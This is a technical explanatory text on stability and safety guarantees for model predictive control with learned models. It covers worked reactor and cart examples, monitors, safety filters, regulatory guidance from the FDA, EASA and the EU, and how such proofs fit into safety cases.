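Many theorems, including the robustness theorem by Allan and colleagues, guarantee stability for a "sufficiently small" error but give no threshold to compare with a measured error. Nobody can therefore confirm that such a theorem covers a particular machine.

A certificate gives the threshold on model error as a number for a particular model, cost and horizon, as in the pendulum example of Moldenhauer and colleagues. The pendulum model's actual error is below the threshold, so the theorem applies if the constants estimated on a grid are right. If a model's error is above the threshold, the theorem does not apply, and the closed loop may be stable or unstable.

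A formula whose constants depend on the unknown plant becomes a certificate only once an engineer has bounded every constant.

### Solvers that stop early

An optimiser has to finish before the next control input is due. The theorem by Allan and colleagues still holds if the optimiser stops early, provided its plan has an objective value no higher than that of the patched old plan. A controller can check this condition at every step. Many fast controllers run only one or a few iterations per measurement, starting from the previous result.

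Chen, Bullo and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Sampled-data Systems*, prove that one solver iteration can be enough for stability. They assume that each iteration brings any two candidate solutions closer together by a fixed factor, and that the plant would contract if it always received the exact solution. Then, for any number of iterations n, the loop is exponentially stable if the sampling interval is below a threshold. This threshold depends on the Lipschitz constants of the plant and solver, and rises with n up to a limit.

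The reactor shows why. Suppose each iteration removes 10 per cent of the gap between the current input and the optimal one, −2.414x, and the plant holds the result until the next measurement. For up to five iterations, a direct calculation gives stability whenever

0.9ⁿ e^τ < 1.

The solver must therefore reduce its error faster than the plant magnifies a deviation. One iteration is enough for τ < 0.105, and five are enough for τ < 0.53. Either way, the computer must run at least about 9.5 iterations per time unit.

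The solver may also use an inexact model, as long as the real plant contracts under the feedback that the model produces. However, Chen and colleagues apply their theorem to MPC only for linear plants. Planning problems with neural networks often have several local minima, which violates the assumption about the solver because plans that start near different minima do not approach each other.

### Networks that imitate the controller

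Another way to save time is to train a network to reproduce the control inputs that the optimiser computes. The network's imitation error adds to the model error. If the control input it produces is wrong by at most η, and an input error shifts the next state by at most λ times its size, the total disturbance per step is at most λη + ε. In the earlier tube example, with ε = 0.05 and λ = 1, an imitation error of 0.03 widens the tube from 0.25 to 0.40.

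Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, start by choosing η. They design an MPC that tolerates any input error up to that size, then train a network on its inputs. To validate the network, they simulate trajectories from random starting states until each reaches the terminal set. A trajectory passes if the network stays within η of the MPC at every state along it. Hoeffding's inequality turns the share that pass into a lower bound on the probability of success, by subtracting

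√(ln(2/δ)/(2p))

from it, where p is the number of trajectories and 1 − δ the confidence.

Hoeffding's inequality requires about 26,500 trajectories to show with 99 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of trajectories succeed, even if all of those tested pass. The formula in the previous section for runs without a failure requires only 459, but Hoeffding's inequality can also be used when some trajectories fail.

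A conventional local controller can replace the network inside the terminal set, so the imitation error need not keep the state away from the target. But the validation uses the model as the plant, so it tests only the imitation, and the model error still has to be bounded separately.

Ghezzi, Reiter and colleagues, in *Rollout Then Optimize*, keep part of the optimiser. Their network proposes a whole trajectory, and a single Newton step then improves it. If the network's inputs are within ε_u of the MPC's, the remaining excess cost is at most a constant times ε_u². That constant contains the square of

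(L^N − 1)/(L − 1),

which is about 35,000 for L = 1.2 and N = 20. With ε_u = 0.01, the bound is therefore 3.5 times the remaining constants. The proof also omits the change in the MPC's own input between the two trajectories, which would make the constant larger still.

In a simulated quadcopter test, the method came close to a fully converged MPC in about half the computing time. Its stability result requires a "sufficiently small" ε_u, so it establishes that a suitable value exists but not how small it must be. The simplified Newton step that Ghezzi and colleagues recommend in practice also lacks the quadratic convergence that the cost bound depends on.

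### When the controller has to estimate the state

If sensors are noisy or measure only part of the state, an observer estimates the full state by combining the model's prediction with the measurements. For a linear plant with an exact model, engineers can design the observer and the feedback separately, and the loop is stable if both designs are. If the model is wrong, the loop can be unstable even when both designs are stable.

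Suppose the reactor's controller applies u = −2.414x̂, where the estimate x̂ follows

dx̂/dt = x̂ + u + g(x − x̂).

A small gain g filters out more sensor noise. With an exact model, any g above 1 gives a stable loop. If the real input is only 70 per cent as strong as in the model, the loop is stable only if g exceeds 2.05. With g = 1.5 it is unstable, although the same plant would settle at a rate of 0.69 if the controller used x directly.

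If a sensor reads 0.02 too high, offset-free MPC brings the reading to zero and leaves the real state at −0.02. Detecting this bias takes a second sensor or regular calibration.

Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, note that earlier deterministic guarantees for imitating networks require the full state. They train a recurrent network to replace the observer and the optimiser together, so that it computes inputs directly from measurements. During training they also fit a Lyapunov function V and penalise violations of

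aV_(k+2) + V_(k+1) − (1 + a)V_k ≤ −S_k, with a ≥ 0,

where S_k is positive away from the target. This condition lets V rise temporarily. With a = 1, for example, the values 1, 1.1 and 0.6 make the left-hand side −0.3.

The loop is practically stable if the condition holds, up to a constant and a term for bounded noise, along every possible trajectory. During training, Xie and colleagues can check the condition only on sampled trajectories, so they validate the result statistically on a simulated chemical reactor. They use V to improve the training and do not present it as a certificate for the whole region.

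### Plants that change

An error bound fitted to past data may not hold after the plant has worn. Suppose deposits reduce the reactor's cooling by 1 per cent of its original strength each month. Under the control law u = −2.414x, disturbances decay half as fast after 29 months and stop decaying in the 59th. Regularly measuring how fast the reactor recovers from small disturbances would reveal the decline long before then.

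If the engineer can put an upper bound on the rate of wear, they can calculate how long the guarantee will hold. For example, if the reactor's proportional error c is 0.1 today and grows by at most 0.01 a month, it stays below the limit of 0.414 for at least 31 months. A robot's dynamics change as soon as it picks up a load, so its error bound has to cover every load it may carry.

Online adaptation updates the model while the plant is running. In *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning*, Patil (2026) updates a neural ODE using stored trajectory segments. The network predicts each segment from its measured starting state, and the prediction error determines how the weights change. Patil shows that the update gradient equals a positive semidefinite matrix times the weight error, plus a bounded remainder, and then uses a Lyapunov function to prove that, with suitable settings, the weight error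 eventually stays below a fixed bound.

This Lyapunov function measures how far the weights are from their best values, not how far the plant is from its target. The proof assumes that the plant's state stays bounded, so using the result to prove that the controlled plant is stable would be circular. In the experiments, Patil keeps the state bounded with a separate stabilising input.

The proof also assumes that the best weights are constant, so it does not cover a plant that keeps changing. After a sudden change, the stored data describe the old plant until new data replace them. Longer trajectory segments contain more information, but the constants in the proof grow with segment length, as in any Gronwall bound.

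The method had the lowest median prediction error on three of four simulated control tasks with noisy velocity measurements. The experiments did not test whether an MPC using the learned models would be stable.

Updating the model of a running MPC changes its value function V. If an update can raise V by 20 per cent and each control step lowers it by 10 per cent, the controller needs at least two steps between updates for V to fall overall. Schoellig and colleagues list continual learning that preserves closed-loop guarantees as one of the field's open challenges.

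### Stability is not safety

A stable machine can still cause an accident before it settles at its target. For example, a cart that returns to its target like a lightly damped spring, with a damping ratio of 0.2, is exponentially stable. But if it starts at rest 1 metre from the target, it overshoots by 0.53 metres, so it would hit a wall 0.3 metres past the target.

Safety requires the state to stay within its limits at all times. Schoellig and colleagues point out that a system within its limits now may already be unable to avoid violating them later. For example, a cart that moves at 2 metres per second and can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared needs at least 1 metre to stop. If a wall is half a metre ahead, the cart is still within its limits, but no input can prevent a collision.

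A safety proof therefore uses an invariant set, a set of permitted states that the controller can always keep the plant inside. For the cart, this set contains the states in which the stopping distance is no longer than the distance to the wall. A machine can also be safe without being stable. For example, a cart that drives back and forth forever, well away from the wall, never settles at a resting point.

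### Monitors and fallback controllers

Monitors can test some of the theorem's conditions during operation. The simplest monitor compares each one-step prediction with the next measurement. If the difference exceeds ε plus the largest possible sensor error, the error bound is wrong and the guarantee no longer applies. Other monitors can record computing times, the distance to the nearest training data, or whether V falls as expected. No monitor can confirm the error bound at states the plant has not yet visited.

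A monitor must also react while a fallback controller can still recover the plant. Switching the controller off is not a safe fallback for an unstable plant such as the reactor. Suppose the reactor's input is limited to |u| ≤ 1. Full cooling then cannot bring the temperature back down once the deviation x reaches 1. If a fault switches off the cooling and the fallback controller takes 0.2 time units to start, the deviation grows by 22 per cent during the delay. Normal operation must therefore stay below x = 0.82, so that the fallback controller starts before x reaches 1.

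A safety filter checks each proposed input before the plant receives it and changes it as little as possible. It works with any controller. Schoellig and colleagues describe three main types:

- Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set in advance. The computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.
- A control barrier function b is positive inside a safe set and zero on its boundary. The filter limits how fast b may fall. Such a function is usually cheaper to obtain, but it may cover only part of the largest safe set, and it is hard to construct for nonlinear plants.
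- A predictive safety filter looks for a short backup plan that leads to a small set known to be safe. If the proposed input allows such a plan, the filter leaves it unchanged.

For the scalar model x⁺ = 1.2x + u with the limit x ≤ 1, the filter allows b = 1 − x to fall by at most half in each step. At x = 0.8, the next state may be at most 0.9, so the filter reduces any input above −0.06 to −0.06. If the model may be wrong by 0.05, the input limit becomes −0.11.

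The filter thus also needs an error bound, but this barrier check needs it for only one step. The check does not depend on the MPC's horizon or value function. It also does not prove stability, since a filtered controller could keep the plant close to a limit indefinitely.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives nonbinding recommendations for devices that adjust treatment automatically from sensor readings, such as insulin pumps and anaesthesia machines. Manufacturers may support an application with a mathematical analysis of stability and robustness. If they do, they should explain why the method suits the device, how its simplifying assumptions affect the results, and how fallback modes compensate for the resulting limitations.

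The guidance also covers most of the conditions in the table above. It recommends that manufacturers consider differences between patients, changes in one patient over time, sensor drift, delays and the physical limits of pumps. The FDA notes that the patient model used for testing will generally differ from the one used for design, and may be more detailed. A simulation that uses the same neural ODE as both model and plant lacks this separation.

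If a sensor disconnects, for example, a device could continue treatment at a preset rate and alert the user. The design then has to allow for the user's reaction time. The guidance gives no specific recommendations for designing learned controllers and advises manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency. However, it calls for a description of the model, its training and how well the data represent the intended patients.

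The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence that an AI-based system works safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. This evidence includes robustness testing, performance monitoring and a clear link to the aviation safety assessment. A stability theorem could contribute to this evidence if the region where it holds covers the declared domain.

EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. EASA (2026) also published a draft concept paper that covers reinforcement learning and operations without a human present, and took comments on it until August. EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly developing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International (2025) gave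 June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* committee page listed a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). Products that need third-party assessment include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

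The regulation defines a safety function by its role in reducing a risk. A learned monitor that stops a robot when someone approaches would therefore perform a safety function. An MPC that only moves the robot's arm probably would not, unless the design relies on it to keep the arm away from people. The testing company Intertek (2025) interprets the law's term "self-evolving" to cover most machine-learning components, even those that stop learning before use.

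Under the regulation, a digital change such as online adaptation can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a hazard that requires additional protection. A manufacturer that plans to update a model in service should therefore include the updates in its original risk assessment. The EU has also exempted machinery from direct application of its AI Act, according to *Artificial Intelligence* from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. The European Commission can instead set requirements for high-risk AI under machinery law.

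### A stability proof in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For a robot arm beside a worker, the main claim might be that the arm will not injure the worker. A stability theorem could support the narrower claim that the arm returns to its path after a push of a given size. Showing that the arm stays within its permitted space as it returns would require an invariant set or a tube.

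Each condition of the theorem needs its own evidence, such as identification data for the error bound, timing records for the solver and an inspection schedule for wear. The safety case must also explain how a monitor detects a failed condition and what the fallback controller does then. The theorem is not evidence for other claims, such as the claim that a camera will detect a worker.

A very conservative theorem can improve a design even if nobody can verify its conditions, though engineers can disagree about how much it adds. The proofs give reasons to make the model exact at the target (which also helped in simulations), replan more often when the model is poor, and include feedback in the predictions. The conditions also help engineers decide what the monitors should check.

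One objection to relying on a stability guarantee is that a theorem provides little assurance about a particular machine if its conditions can't be verified. Hertneck and colleagues write that the imitation errors permitted by earlier results are typically too small to achieve. Xie and colleagues point out that an MPC with an observer may work well in practice even when a design with formal guarantees is intractable. If the model error is above the proven threshold, the theorem provides no basis for distinguishing a good controller from a bad one, and citing it in a safety case may give reviewers false confidence.

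In certification, the theorem cannot replace any of the evidence from tests until the engineer can show that the machine's error is below the threshold.
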